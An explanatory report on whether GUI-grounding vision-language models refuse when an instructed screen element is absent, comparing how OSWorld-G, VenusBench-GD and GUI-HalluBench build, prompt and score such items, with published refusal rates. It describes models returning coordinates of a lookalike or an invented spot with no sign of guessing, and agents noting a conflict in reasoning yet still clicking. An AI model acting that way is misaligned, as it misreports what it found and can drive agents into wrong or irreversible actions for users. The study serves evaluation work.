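# Why vision-language models that locate on-screen elements rarely refuse when the element is absent

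## What does it mean to locate an on-screen element, and what counts as refusing?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text. Developers usually build one by joining an image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers, to a large language model of the kind behind chatbots. The combined model can caption a photograph or read a receipt. It can also take a screenshot and an instruction such as "click the Save button" and return the button's position. Researchers call this task GUI grounding, after the graphical user interface (the windows, icons and menus through which people operate computers and phones). A grounding model is a vision-language model trained or mainly used for GUI grounding.

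When an instruction names something that isn't on the screen, a person would say so. Most grounding models return a position anyway, with no sign that it is a guess.

### From an instruction to a position

The demand for GUI grounding comes from agents, programs that carry out a task on a computer over many steps. Early agents mostly worked from the code behind the screen, such as a web page's HTML. *SeeClick* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) lists the drawbacks: the code is often unavailable on iPhones and in desktop software, it is very long, it leaves out layout and images, and its format differs between platforms. An agent that works from screenshots avoids these problems, but it has to turn an instruction such as "open the mail program" into a pointer position. General-purpose models of the time did this poorly. On the test that Cheng and colleagues built, OpenAI's GPT-4V clicked the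 right place 16.2% of the time, compared with 53.4% for SeeClick, a smaller model they had trained for the task. Some agents use one model for everything, while others use a planner that decides the next step and passes an instruction to a separate grounding model.

For example, a screenshot 1,280 pixels wide and 720 high might show a Linux desktop with a few icons in a dock at the bottom. The icon for the mail program Thunderbird fills the rectangle from (600, 660) at its top left to (660, 710) at its bottom right. The first instruction is "open Thunderbird". The second is "open Firefox", but the screen shows no Firefox icon or any other trace of that browser. The second is an absent-target instruction, meaning that no element in the screenshot satisfies it.

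| Output format | "Open Thunderbird" | "Open Firefox", with a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Point | click (0.49, 0.95) | [-1, -1] |
| Box | [600, 660, 660, 710] | "No such icon" |
| Tool call | left_click, coordinate [630, 685] | confirm, status "failed", with a reason |

The point follows SeeClick's convention, in which each number is a fraction of the screen's width or height. The box gives the left, top, right and bottom edges in pixels. A tool call is a structured request that the agent's software executes and then returns a new screenshot. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation, the company's model, Claude, has 17 such actions and gives positions in screenshot pixels. Google's *Computer use* documentation uses a grid from 0 to 1,000 in each direction, on which the same click would be x 492, y 951.

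The refusals in the right-hand column come from three projects. In *VenusBench-GD*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) prompt the model to output [-1, -1], a point outside every screen, if it judges the task infeasible. In *Evaluating and Easing Hallucinations for GUI Grounding*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) use "No such icon" as the reference answer for missing icons. *LookAgain* (2026) gives its model one tool for drawing a box and another, "confirm", that can report the instruction as not applicable. None of Claude's 17 actions can report a missing target, so Claude refuses with an ordinary text reply and no tool call. Here, a refusal means any output that indicates the target is missing, in words or by an agreed code.

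When the requested element is absent, the usual failure is to return the position of a similar one. Given "open Firefox" on a screen without Firefox, the model returns (0.49, 0.95), the position of the mail icon, and the agent opens the mail program. Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025) describe this mix-up in *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, and argue that models must reject infeasible instructions to keep agents out of states they cannot recover from. Opening a mail program is fairly harmless, but a stray click in a payment form might not be. Models can also return a position where there is no similar element. According to the *T2T Technical Report* (2026), which describes a system for turning video tutorials into training data for agents, standard grounding models often place an absent element where such elements usually appear, such as a close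 button near the top right corner.

The formal definition of the task leaves little room for any other answer. *GoClick* (2026) writes it as

c = g(I, L; φ)

where I is the screenshot, L the description, φ the model's parameters, and c the coordinates of the target element, as a box or a centre point. The formula takes for granted that there is a target element. No value of c stands for "none", and anyone who wants one has to add it, as Zhou and the others did.

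### How models learn the task, and how researchers score it

For a valid instruction, an annotator has drawn a box around the right element, with left, top, right and bottom edges at l, t, r and b. The predicted point (x, y) is correct if l ≤ x ≤ r and t ≤ y ≤ b. If the model returns a box, researchers commonly take its centre as the point. Accuracy is the share of instructions for which the point lands inside the annotated box. *GUI-Libra* (2026) still uses this rule, two years after SeeClick. Points just outside the box get no credit, although Cheng and colleagues found that most of SeeClick's wrong clicks fell near the target. The rule can't score an absent-target instruction, because there is no box to compare the point with.

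Models learn grounding in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, developers take a model with general abilities and train it on examples with known answers, adjusting its parameters to make those answers more probable. SeeClick's examples paired a screenshot and an instruction with text such as "click (0.49, 0.40)", and the full mix contained about a million examples.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. For a grounding model, the reward can be as simple as one point for an answer inside the box and zero for one outside it. Zhou and colleagues describe a shift in the field from the first method to this one, though many developers use both in turn.

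Kim, Son and Oh (2026), in *IGG*, show why it matters to fine-tune a model before applying reinforcement learning. They wanted models to uncover hidden elements, sometimes by dragging an obstacle out of the way, but three open models never produced a drag on the held-out test tasks. Reinforcement learning can only reward actions that a model already tries occasionally, so they first fine-tuned on successful demonstrations to teach the missing actions. They then rewarded clicks that hit the target and penalised wrong or wasted ones.

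Early tests gave developers no reason to train models to refuse. ScreenSpot, which Cheng and colleagues released with SeeClick, was the first benchmark made for GUI grounding, according to *GUI-Actor* (2025), and held 1,272 instructions for phones, desktops and web pages. Its four annotators took screenshots during their ordinary use of apps and sites, drew boxes around elements they often clicked, and then wrote a command for each box. Every instruction therefore has a target, and a refusal is always a mistake. By 2025 the best models scored above 90% on a corrected version, ScreenSpot-v2, but that score doesn't measure what they do when the target is missing.

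Many later benchmarks made the search harder but still assumed that the target was on the screen. Those surveyed in *GlassGround* (2026) add tiny targets in professional software, overlapping windows and altered layouts, and GlassGround itself uses pictures of physical screens from wearable cameras. OSWorld-G and VenusBench-GD brought absent targets into the mainstream tests in 2025.

An older exception is *A Dataset for Interactive Vision-Language Navigation with Unknown Command Feasibility* (Burns, Arsan and colleagues, 2022), for which people attempted written commands in 125 Android apps and recorded whether each was possible. Of 4,707 attempts, they marked 911 as impossible, 159 as unclear and 300 as premature, meaning that something else had to happen first or that they could not work out how to do it. These proportions are partly by design, since Burns and colleagues deliberately tested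 some commands in apps that those commands had not been written for. But 16.8% of the infeasible tasks had been written for the app in which they were tested. The dataset covers whole tasks over many screens, though, not the position of one element in one screenshot.

### Four ways for a target to be missing

Sometimes the element does not exist anywhere in the application. One command that Burns and colleagues tried in the music app Spotify was to open the settings and clear the search history. The request was reasonable, but the settings had only a "delete cache" option. A sensible person would report that the requested option doesn't exist and perhaps mention the cache button, but wouldn't press it unasked, because it does something else.

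An element can also exist but be out of sight, further down the page, inside a closed menu or behind a pop-up. The *T2T Technical Report* mentions dropdown menus that had already closed when the video frame was captured. A person still tries to reach the element by scrolling, opening the menu, dismissing the pop-up, waiting for the page to load or dragging the obstructing window aside, and then clicks it. Kim and colleagues built 601 tasks of this sort. People succeeded on 94.6% in their human study, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 79.4%, and the best open model on 31.6%. Bringing the element into view was harder than finding it once it was visible. One open model, Qwen3-VL, went from 30.8% to 33.9% when the researchers told it which kind of action to take, and to 81.9% when they performed the action for it.

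In a single screenshot, an option that does not exist and an option two scrolls down can look exactly the same. Only exploration, or prior knowledge of the app, tells them apart. For a model that gets one screenshot and has to return one position, the right output is therefore the same in both cases: the target is not here. What should happen next is a question for whatever runs the agent. A refusal from a grounding model is a statement about one picture, and it need not mean that the task is hopeless. (Two of Kim and colleagues' seven kinds of task, about a quarter of the total, fall outside even this description, since the target is in plain view but inactive for some seconds, or indistinguishable from its neighbours until the pointer hovers over it.)

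Near-miss instructions are harder to judge. They request an absent target but differ from a valid instruction in a single detail, such as text, colour, type or position. Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, give the example of a request for the red button on a screen where every button is blue. The sensible response depends on the stakes and the number of candidates. If the request is for the red Submit button and the only Submit button is blue, most people would probably press it, perhaps mentioning the colour. If the request is to delete invoice 1043 and the list shows only 1034, they should stop and ask.

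Huang and colleagues take the strict view throughout that the model should stop and never substitute another element. That seems a fair rule for a grounding model, which often has no information about what is at stake. But it means that a score on near-miss instructions partly measures literalness, which users will not always want.

Zhang and colleagues also distinguish a near-miss from an ordinary mix-up. In what they call confusion, the right element is on the screen but the model picks its neighbour, such as "Table Tennis" instead of "Tennis". In fabrication, the model gives coordinates for something that is not there, such as 17 November in a calendar view that does not include that date. Refusal is the correct response only in cases of fabrication, since a model that refused to find the Tennis icon would also be wrong.

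The remaining case is an instruction that contradicts itself. Zhou and colleagues include a request for a blue circular icon in the "upper left right corner", which no screen could satisfy. A person would ask which corner was meant, or would see only one blue circle at the top of the screen and click it. Huang and colleagues describe a different contradiction, an instruction to click the delete button in order to save a file. The button may be visible, and a grounding model could locate it correctly, but the action conflicts with its purpose. A sensible person would ask about the purpose before clicking. Strictly speaking, this is not an absent-target instruction. If a planner passed on only the words "click the delete button", the grounding model could not detect the conflict.

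### Missing targets and harmful requests

In most writing about AI, "refusal" means declining a request because it is harmful. Here it means declining because the requested element is not on the screen. If a model is asked to press "Transfer all funds" on a stranger's bank account, the button is visible, and the reason to decline is what the click would do. A request to click an absent Firefox icon is harmless, but the model has reason to decline because no correct position exists. Google's interface handles harm separately from position. Alongside a click and its coordinates, the response may include a safety decision that allows the action, requires the user's confirmation or blocks it, so even a blocked click has coordinates.

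Huang and colleagues treat infeasible instructions as honest mistakes by users, but warn that carrying them out blindly can still lead to irreversible operations, endless loops or leaks of private data. They also describe agents that mention the conflict in their written reasoning but still output a click. This does not count as refusing, because the agent's software executes the click regardless of the text before it.

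## How is refusal tested and scored?

A test of refusal needs more than the usual point-in-box rule. Its designers must decide how to write absent-target instructions, whether to tell the model that it may refuse, and which replies to count as refusals. OSWorld-G (Xie and colleagues), VenusBench-GD (Zhou and colleagues) and GUI-HalluBench (Zhang and colleagues) show how far these decisions can differ.

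### Writing instructions that have no target

For OSWorld-G, Xie and colleagues took screenshots from earlier models' attempts at OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks. Annotators who knew the software well wrote the instructions, drew the boxes and tried the results in the real programs, taking about half an hour per item. Of the 564 items, 54 have no target. These include the request for a missing Firefox icon and an instruction to click the email address of Cindy Williams when nobody of that name is on the screen. Xie and colleagues expect such instructions to come from users' mistakes and from planners that produce steps involving absent elements.

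In 900 of VenusBench-GD's 6,166 items, the instruction nearly matches a real element but describes one that is not on the screen. Zhou and colleagues wrote these instructions by taking a valid one and changing the text, type, position or appearance it gave for the element until nothing on the screen matched. Examples include a request for the text "Create a Java Project" in the bottom-left corner, and a request for the text at 2:35 PM in the upper right corner when that text is in the upper left.

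To build GUI-HalluBench, Zhang and colleagues collected about 5,000 interfaces in English and Chinese, and used detection software and human reviewers to list every icon and piece of text on each one. Three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Qwen3-Max) received each screenshot and its list, and judged whether the screen would suit a trick question. For suitable screens, each model proposed an element that would fit the theme but was missing. For a phone's control panel, the models proposed "Dark Mode", "Security Lock" and "Battery Saver" icons. A human annotator, who didn't know which model had made each proposal, chose the security lock. Three more annotators then checked each item, and it counted only if all three agreed, which happened 96.7% of the time. About 60% of the benchmark's 2,000 instructions name a nonexistent element. The rest have a real target and a lookalike that might distract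 the model.

These items call for different abilities. When PowerPoint is not on the screen, a model can refuse a request to find it by noticing that nothing there looks like PowerPoint. To refuse the 2:35 PM request, it has to find the right text and then notice that the position is wrong. A model that matches only the most distinctive words in an instruction could do well on missing objects and fail nearly every near-miss.

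### What the model is told, and which replies count

The standard prompt in VenusBench-GD instructs the model to output the centre point of the element as [x,y], or [-1,-1] if it thinks the task is infeasible. The prompt's example of infeasibility is that "the task is not related to the image", but the instructions in the 900 items are related to their screenshots. For instance, an instruction may name text that is on the screen but place it in the wrong corner. A model that takes the prompt's example literally therefore has some reason to click.

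On VenusBench-GD, Zhou and colleagues give credit for a refusal only if it takes the exact form that the prompt prescribes. This is usually [-1,-1], but they use each model's recommended prompt and accept a set phrase if that prompt specifies one. Under the standard prompt, "There is no such button" scores zero. The refusal rate therefore depends on both whether the model noticed that the element was absent and whether it reported this in the prescribed form. A score near zero could come from a failure at either step.

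GUI-HalluBench's prompt doesn't allow the model to refuse. It ends with "The output must be only [x1,y1,x2,y2]." But the reference answer for a missing icon is "No such icon", so a model has to disobey the prompt to be right. Zhang and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it contains no box coordinates and explicitly indicates that the icon does not exist or that the model can't locate it. They use simple rules to check for the coordinate pattern and for phrases such as "not found", and a small language model to judge replies with indirect wording.

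This design has some merit, because a grounding model inside an agent may well receive a prompt that does not allow refusal, and it is useful to know what happens then. But the resulting scores partly measure how readily a model breaks a formatting rule. A model that follows instructions exactly would score zero even if it could tell that the icon was missing.

For OSWorld-G, Xie and colleagues describe the point-in-box rule, which doesn't cover the 54 absent-target items. For the Cindy Williams item, they expect the model to take no action. This standard is looser than the other two because it seems to cover silence as well as an explicit statement.

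The same reply can therefore pass one test and fail another. "There is no Firefox icon" counts as a refusal in GUI-HalluBench but as an error under the standard VenusBench-GD prompt. A bare [-1,-1] passes in VenusBench-GD, but it contains no explicit statement that GUI-HalluBench's rules could match, so the outcome there would depend on the judging model.

### Refusal rate and false refusal rate

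Two fractions describe how a model uses refusal:

refusal rate = absent-target instructions refused ÷ all absent-target instructions

false refusal rate = valid instructions refused ÷ all valid instructions

Only a gap between the refusal rate and the false refusal rate is evidence that a model compared the instruction with the screen. A program that answered [-1,-1] to everything, without looking at the screen, would have a rate of 100% on both measures, and a model that never refuses has a rate of 0% on both. A model that refused at random half the time would refuse about 27 of the 54 absent-target items in OSWorld-G and about 255 of the 510 valid ones, or 50% of each.

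The main results for all three benchmarks include a refusal rate, which Zhang and colleagues call the rejection rate, but no false refusal rate. Refusing a valid instruction and clicking in the wrong place both lower a model's accuracy, and the published accuracy figures don't separate the two. If a model clicks correctly on 70% of valid instructions, we know only that it refused at most 30% of them. The difference matters to users because a false refusal leaves the agent waiting, while a wrong click sends it somewhere else.

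To measure false refusals fairly, a test has to give the model the same option to refuse on valid items as on absent-target items. It is unclear whether VenusBench-GD does this. Zhou and colleagues mark the sentence about [-1,-1] as the refusal part of the prompt, which could mean that they left it out for valid instructions. If so, the valid items would show little about false refusals, and a model could tell which items to refuse just from the presence of that sentence.

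Overall scores are even less informative. The OSWorld-G total covers all 564 items, including the 54 without a target. One published total, 50.9%, matches 287 of 564, but no whole number out of 510 rounds to it. A model that located every real element and never refused would score 90.4% (510 of 564). The table gives the same calculation for the other two benchmarks.

| | OSWorld-G | VenusBench-GD | GUI-HalluBench |
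|---|---|---|---|
| Absent-target items | 54 of 564 | 900 of 6,166 | about 1,200 of 2,000 |
| Total for a perfect locator that never refuses | 90.4% | 85.4% | 50% |
| Total for a program that always refuses | 9.6% | 14.6% | 50% |

GUI-HalluBench's headline score works out to the plain mean of four percentages: accuracy on real targets and refusal rate on missing ones, each in English and in Chinese. Real and missing targets therefore count equally, although there are more missing ones. A model that locates every real target but never refuses would score 50%, the same as a program that always refuses.

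Very different models can also tie on OSWorld-G. Suppose one model refuses all 54 absent-target instructions and gets 408 of the 510 valid ones right, or 80%. Another never refuses and gets 462 valid ones right, or 90.6%. Both have 462 correct answers and a total score of 81.9%. The total doesn't show which model refuses, and that would matter to someone choosing one for an agent that handles payments. A fairly large improvement in refusal would also be hard to spot in the total, since ten more correct refusals would add less than two points. VenusBench-GD also has a subtotal for its advanced tasks. Absent-target items make up a third of these, so a model that never refuses can score at most 66.8% on them.

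### How much can 54 items show?

If a model refuses 4 of the 54 absent-target instructions in OSWorld-G, its refusal rate is 7.4%. But 54 is a small sample, and a different set of 54 such instructions might have produced 2 refusals or 8.

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that fit the observed result. For small counts, statisticians often use Wilson's method, which keeps every true rate r for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors:

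|4/54 − r| ≤ 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/54)

Solving for r gives a refusal rate of about 3% to 18% on absent-target instructions, which is a wide range but well below half.

A score of zero is also imprecise. If a model's true refusal rate is r, its chance of refusing none of 54 independent items is (1 − r)⁵⁴. At r = 6.6%, that chance is 2.5%, the usual cutoff for one end of a 95% interval. A score of 0% on OSWorld-G is therefore consistent with a true refusal rate anywhere from zero to about one in fifteen. With no refusals on the 900 items of VenusBench-GD, the upper limit would be about 0.4%.

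Comparisons between models need the same caution. Suppose one model refuses four of the 54 items and another refuses none. If the two were equally inclined to refuse, each refusal would be as likely to come from one as from the other, and all four would come from the same model one time in eight. That is too often to conclude that the models differ. A model that refuses 20 of the 54 clearly differs from one that refuses none, however, so OSWorld-G can distinguish models that sometimes refuse from models that hardly ever do.

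GUI-HalluBench falls in between. It gives separate refusal rates for English and Chinese, each based on about 600 items, so a rate near 50% is uncertain by about four percentage points either way.

All these intervals account only for sampling error. They are reliable only if the items are independent, each one really has no target, and together they resemble the instructions a developer cares about. An interval from 900 near-misses made by one process can be narrow yet misstate the refusal rate on those instructions.

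### Are the items sound?

Proving that an element is absent takes more work than drawing a box around one that is present, because the annotator has to search the whole screen and rule out anything that might reasonably match the description. Zhang and colleagues have the most thorough procedure for this. They list every element on each screen and require three reviewers to agree.

To compare annotation quality, Zhou and colleagues drew 500 items from each of six benchmarks, including their own, and had annotators check the pooled items without knowing their sources. The annotators found faults in 14.2% of the OSWorld-G items and 2.6% of those from VenusBench-GD. The OSWorld-G faults were boxes that were badly sized or out of place (9.2% of the sample), instructions that fitted several elements when only one had a label (2.6%), and boxes around something that didn't match the instruction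 (2.4%). The check doesn't show how many of OSWorld-G's absent-target items are faulty, because all three kinds of fault require a box and no category covered items whose supposedly absent target is on the screen.

The 14.2% figure is therefore a reason to distrust small differences in OSWorld-G's clicking scores, but it is weak evidence about its refusal scores. Zhou and colleagues also trained the annotators, so the check may favour their conventions about where a box should end. The error rate among the 54 items is unknown, but each mistaken item would shift the refusal rate by up to 1.9 points, which is small compared with the sampling error.

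Human performance on VenusBench-GD gives some indirect evidence that its absent-target items are valid. People scored about 96% on these items, 17.8 points above the best model. If many of the altered instructions had still matched something on the screen, or had been too ambiguous for people to judge, the human score would probably have been lower.

Another worry about VenusBench-GD is that its results include five models whose mistakes helped determine which items it contains. Zhou and colleagues ran these models on a large pool of candidate items and removed most of those that all five got right. They sent items where the models agreed on a wrong answer back to annotators, then sorted the rest by difficulty. Items that at most one model got right counted as difficult, and items that two or three got right counted as medium. They aimed for a 4:4:2 ratio of difficult, medium and easy items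 in the final benchmark.

Zhou and colleagues don't specify whether this procedure covered the absent-target items, but their results show that the ratio can't hold for them. Four of the five models refuse almost nothing, so for nearly every absent-target item, at most one model was right. Almost all of these items would count as difficult, leaving too few to make up the other 60%. Either they skipped the selection or the ratio didn't apply to them. Either way, selection can't explain why those four models score near zero, because models that refuse nothing would score zero on any selection of absent-target items.

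GUI-HalluBench has a similar overlap. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 helped propose its missing elements, and Zhang and colleagues then tested GPT-4o and a Gemini 2.0 system. The direction of any bias is hard to guess. A model might more easily recognise that an element is missing if it had suggested that sort of element itself. But the proposals were meant to sound plausible, and a model may also be inclined to see elements that it finds plausible.

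### When the nearest match might be the helpful answer

Most people would press a blue Submit button when asked for a red one. Similarly, a human assistant asked to click the 2:35 PM text in the upper right would probably click it even if it were in the upper left. Zhou and colleagues count anything except a refusal as an error, so their benchmark arguably penalises a model for being helpful.

OSWorld-G is similarly strict about wording, even on items that have a target. One instruction is to collapse the Properties panel by clicking the right arrow. Jedi, the model that Xie and colleagues trained, clicked the panel's "x" instead. They call this click "functionally correct" but still score it as a failure because the instruction specified the arrow. This is consistent if the aim is to measure whether a model follows instructions as worded, though the click would have satisfied a user who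 only wanted the panel out of the way.

One argument for refusing is that the model can't tell which detail is wrong. A person who asks for the 2:35 PM text in the upper right may have confused the corners, or may have meant an item that is in the upper right and misread its time. Clicking the 2:35 PM text in the upper left is right only in the first case. A refusal leaves the choice to the user or the planner, who may know which item was meant, and one more exchange is usually less trouble than a wrong click.

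The errors that models make also weaken the objection, because they aren't what the sensible assistant would do. According to Zhou and colleagues, a model that fails on such an item typically points at the upper right corner, where the text isn't, or picks another object that doesn't fit the description.

The objection is also weak for elements that are missing altogether. If Cindy Williams is not on the screen, no other person's email address can substitute for hers, and the rotation lock on a phone's control panel cannot substitute for a security lock. The objection therefore applies mainly to VenusBench-GD, and mainly to items there in which the altered detail is incidental and the original element is still easy to identify.

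For those items, a yes-or-no score discards useful information. Zhou and colleagues made each one from a valid instruction, and their published examples still show the original element's box. They could therefore report how often a model refuses, clicks the original element, or clicks somewhere else. Readers who think the nearest match is acceptable could then count clicks on the original element as successes. An even more helpful reply would say that nothing matches exactly and give the position of the closest candidate. That reply counts as an error under the standard VenusBench-GD prompt because it isn't [-1,-1], and in GUI-HalluBench because it contains coordinates.

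## How often do models refuse, and why do the tests disagree?

On OSWorld-G and VenusBench-GD, most models built for GUI grounding refuse none or almost none of the instructions whose target is absent. On GUI-HalluBench, some of the same models seem to refuse about four in ten. The first two tests mostly agree, but the third is hard to reconcile with them.

### The first scores, from May 2025

Xie and colleagues tested thirteen models on OSWorld-G, and eight of them refused none of the 54 absent-target instructions. These were UGround, Aguvis, two sizes of ByteDance's UI-TARS, OpenAI's Operator agent, and three sizes of Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL, the largest with 32 billion parameters. OS-Atlas and both sizes of Jedi each refused four (7.4%). ByteDance's general-purpose Seed1.5-VL refused ten (18.5%), and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 21 (38.9%).

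Gemini 2.5 Pro refused most but was not especially good at locating elements. Subtracting the correct refusals from each published total gives the accuracy on the 510 valid instructions, which is about 68% for Seed1.5-VL, 63% for UI-TARS-72B (72 billion parameters) and 46% for Gemini. If many of Gemini's failures on valid instructions were refusals, then some of its 21 correct refusals reflect a general readiness to refuse. The published scores can't rule this out.

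### VenusBench-GD, from December 2025

Zhou and colleagues tested 30 models on 900 near-miss instructions, in English and Chinese. The table shows about half of their results. The last column gives accuracy on the benchmark's basic tasks, in which a valid instruction describes an element by its type, text, position or appearance.

| Model | Kind | Refusal rate, English | Refusal rate, Chinese | Basic accuracy, English |
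|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | general | 78.1% | 67.4% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | general | 63.8% | 55.0% | 77.0% |
| UI-Venus-Ground-72B | grounding | 51.3% | 43.3% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o | general | 43.0% | 33.0% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | general | 40.7% | 35.6% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | general | 31.6% | 25.0% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | general | 30.3% | 18.7% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | general | 25.6% | 25.1% | 79.1% |
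| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | general | 18.1% | 13.8% | 57.4% |
| Jedi-7B | grounding | 11.0% | 6.6% | 54.8% |
| SE-GUI-7B | grounding | 10.6% | 7.4% | 61.9% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | grounding | 5.4% | 5.4% | 38.4% |
| UI-TARS-72B | grounding | 0% | 0% | 67.0% |
| GTA1-32B | grounding | 0% | 0% | 78.9% |
| Holo1.5-72B | grounding | 0% | 0% | 85.2% |

Thirteen of the 18 specialised models refused none of the 900 English instructions. Besides the three at the bottom of the table, they include UGround, Aguvis, CogAgent, GUI-G2, both sizes of OpenCUA, and the 7B versions of UI-TARS, GTA1, Holo1.5 and UI-Venus-Ground. A fourteenth, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, refused two. Holo1.5-72B, from the French firm H Company, was the best of all the models at the basic tasks but never refused. All the general-purpose models refused at least some instructions. InternVL2.5-8B refused only three, while MiniCPM-V4.5 and InternVL3.5, the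 successor to InternVL2.5, refused about 17%.

People scored about 96% on noticing that a target was missing, much better than any model. On instructions that require reasoning, such as picking the cheapest item, they beat the best model by 41.6 points, which implies a human score of about 88%. On instructions that name an element only by its function, they led by 11.8 points, which implies a score of about 81%. Noticing a missing target was therefore the easiest of the three tasks for people, but it was the hardest for most of the specialised models.

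Because a correct click can't be a false refusal, a model's accuracy sets a minimum for the gap between its two refusal rates:

refusal rate − false refusal rate ≥ refusal rate + accuracy − 100%

Using accuracy on the basic tasks, the right-hand side is 54 points for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 41 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 34 for UI-Venus-Ground-72B. If the prompt offered the same way to refuse on valid items, which is uncertain, these three models must have compared the instruction with the screen. For GPT-4o the result is negative because it located only 6.6% of the targets, so its 43% refusal rate might be no better than refusing at random. Gemini 2.5 Pro's basic accuracy of 10.8% is suspiciously low given its score of about 46% on OSWorld-G. Perhaps the set-up didn't suit its coordinate format.

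Larger models do not reliably refuse more. Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate rises from 18.1% at 7B to 78.1% at 72B, but UI-TARS and Holo1.5 stay at zero over the same range. Qwen3-VL refuses 31.6% of the time at 4B, 63.8% at 8B and 25.6% at 30B. The 30B model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so refusal rates across these three models do rise with the number of parameters in use. But that could easily be a coincidence, since InternVL3.5's ordinary 8B model and its 30B mixture of experts refuse equally often.

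Language made a more consistent difference. Of the 15 models that refused at least 1% of the English instructions, 14 refused less often in Chinese, and 12 of those 14 located more real targets in Chinese on the basic tasks. Chinese instructions may make these models more likely to click in general, which would lower both the refusal rate and the false refusal rate.

Zhou and colleagues found that the version of Qwen3-VL-8B that writes out its thinking before answering scored 22.8 points higher than the ordinary version on the reasoning tasks, but refused about as often.

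One reason for caution about the top score is that Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote the benchmark's basic instructions, which annotators then checked. The near-misses appear to be altered versions of such instructions. It is hard to guess whether this helped the model.

### Refusal scores for models released in 2026

Ant Group's *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates on VenusBench-GD for UI-Venus-1.5, the successor to UI-Venus-Ground. The 2B version refuses 76.3% of the time, the 8B version 61.6% and the 30B-A3B version 73.1%. The smallest model refuses most often, within two points of Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Ant Group trained these models to answer [-1,-1] when the element is missing, and its researchers also built VenusBench-GD, which uses the same refusal code. The scores show that even a small grounding model can refuse most near-miss requests when the test matches its training, but they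 are weaker evidence about other prompts and formats.

Reports on newer models often give only total scores. In September 2026, Ant Group's *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* listed VenusBench-GD totals of 80.1% for UI-Venus-2-27B, 75.2% for Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus, 73.9% for ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro and 73.1% for Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6. These totals almost certainly include the absent-target items, because the report's score of 70.2% for the older UI-Venus-Ground-72B matches the total Zhou and colleagues calculated over all 6,166 items.

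The highest total, UI-Venus-2-27B's 80.1%, gives some evidence about refusal. Without refusing anything, the model would need to locate 94% of the valid targets to score that high. Holo1.5-72B, the best locator in the original results, located 74%. Even a model that was perfect on the basic tasks and matched people on the reasoning and functional ones would total only about 81% without refusing. UI-Venus-2-27B therefore very probably refuses a good share of the near-misses, but the share depends on how well it locates valid targets. If it locates 85% of them, it refuses about half of the near-misses, and if it locates 80%, it refuses about four-fifths.

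Total scores suggest that Holo2-30B-A3B, the successor to Holo1.5, rarely refuses. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test with professional software in which every target is present, it scores 66.1%, close to the 68.4% of UI-Venus-1.5-8B. On VenusBench-GD, it scores 59.5%, while UI-Venus scores 72.3%. Correct refusals contribute nine points to the UI-Venus total, so a near-total lack of refusals by Holo2 would explain most of the gap. But the two tests also differ in other ways, and only a separate refusal score could confirm this explanation.

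Small differences between totals deserve little weight. Ant Group researchers ran the same test for the benchmark's own paper and again for the February report, using two Qwen3-VL models with the same names. The 8B model's total fell from 62.3% to 55.1%, and the 30B-A3B model's fell from 60.5% to 52.4%. The larger model's drop is equivalent to about 500 items. It had refused only 230 in the original run, so fewer refusals can explain less than half of the drop, and it must have located fewer real targets too.

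### Do high OSWorld-G totals include the absent-target items?

Nex-AGI's model card for *Nex-N2.5-Pro* reports an OSWorld-G total of 87.4%, ahead of Qwen3.8-Max at 84.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 77.7% and Claude Opus 5 at 76.8%. It gives no refusal score and doesn't specify whether the total covers all 564 items or only the 510 with a target. Developers have reported totals both ways. Ant Group recalculated the OSWorld-G totals of its first UI-Venus models "with the refusal task", which implies that the earlier totals excluded it.

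Rounding gives a partial check on whether the scores cover 564 items or 510. Nex-N2.5-Pro's 87.4% matches 493 correct out of 564, but no whole number out of 510 rounds to 87.4%, since 445 gives 87.3% and 446 gives 87.5%. The totals for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 also fit 564 and not 510, but the smaller Nex-N2.5-mini's 82.9% fits 510 and not 564. This suggests that Nex-N2.5-Pro was scored on 564 items, but doesn't settle it. Nex-AGI took some scores from other developers' reports, so the totals may not all cover the same items, and the check would be useless if the figures are averages over several runs.

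Even then, its refusal rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. With 493 correct answers, the model could have refused all 54 absent-target instructions and located 86.1% of the valid targets, or refused none and located 96.7%. The second seems unlikely because annotators found faults in about one in seven OSWorld-G items. If the model located 90% of the valid targets, it must have refused 34 of the 54, or 63%. If the total covers only the 510 valid items, it doesn't count correct refusals.

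### The conflict with GUI-HalluBench

At CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference, Zhang and colleagues reported rejection rates for grounding models that are far higher than those from the other two tests. The table gives the English results for models that also appear in VenusBench-GD. The last column shows GUI-HalluBench accuracy on real targets.

| Model | OSWorld-G refusal rate | VenusBench-GD refusal rate | GUI-HalluBench refusal rate | GUI-HalluBench accuracy on real targets |
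|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B | 0% | 0% | 41.1% | 50.8% |
| UGround-7B | 0% | 0% | 38.0% | 55.7% |
| Aguvis-7B | 0% | 0% | 38.3% | 48.2% |
| CogAgent-9B | – | 0% | 33.6% | 43.4% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 7.4% | 5.4% | 34.7% | 45.0% |
| Jedi-7B | 7.4% | 11.0% | 43.5% | 63.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | – | 16.7% | 64.0% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | – | 43.0% | 69.4% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | – | 63.8% | 67.8% | 62.2% |

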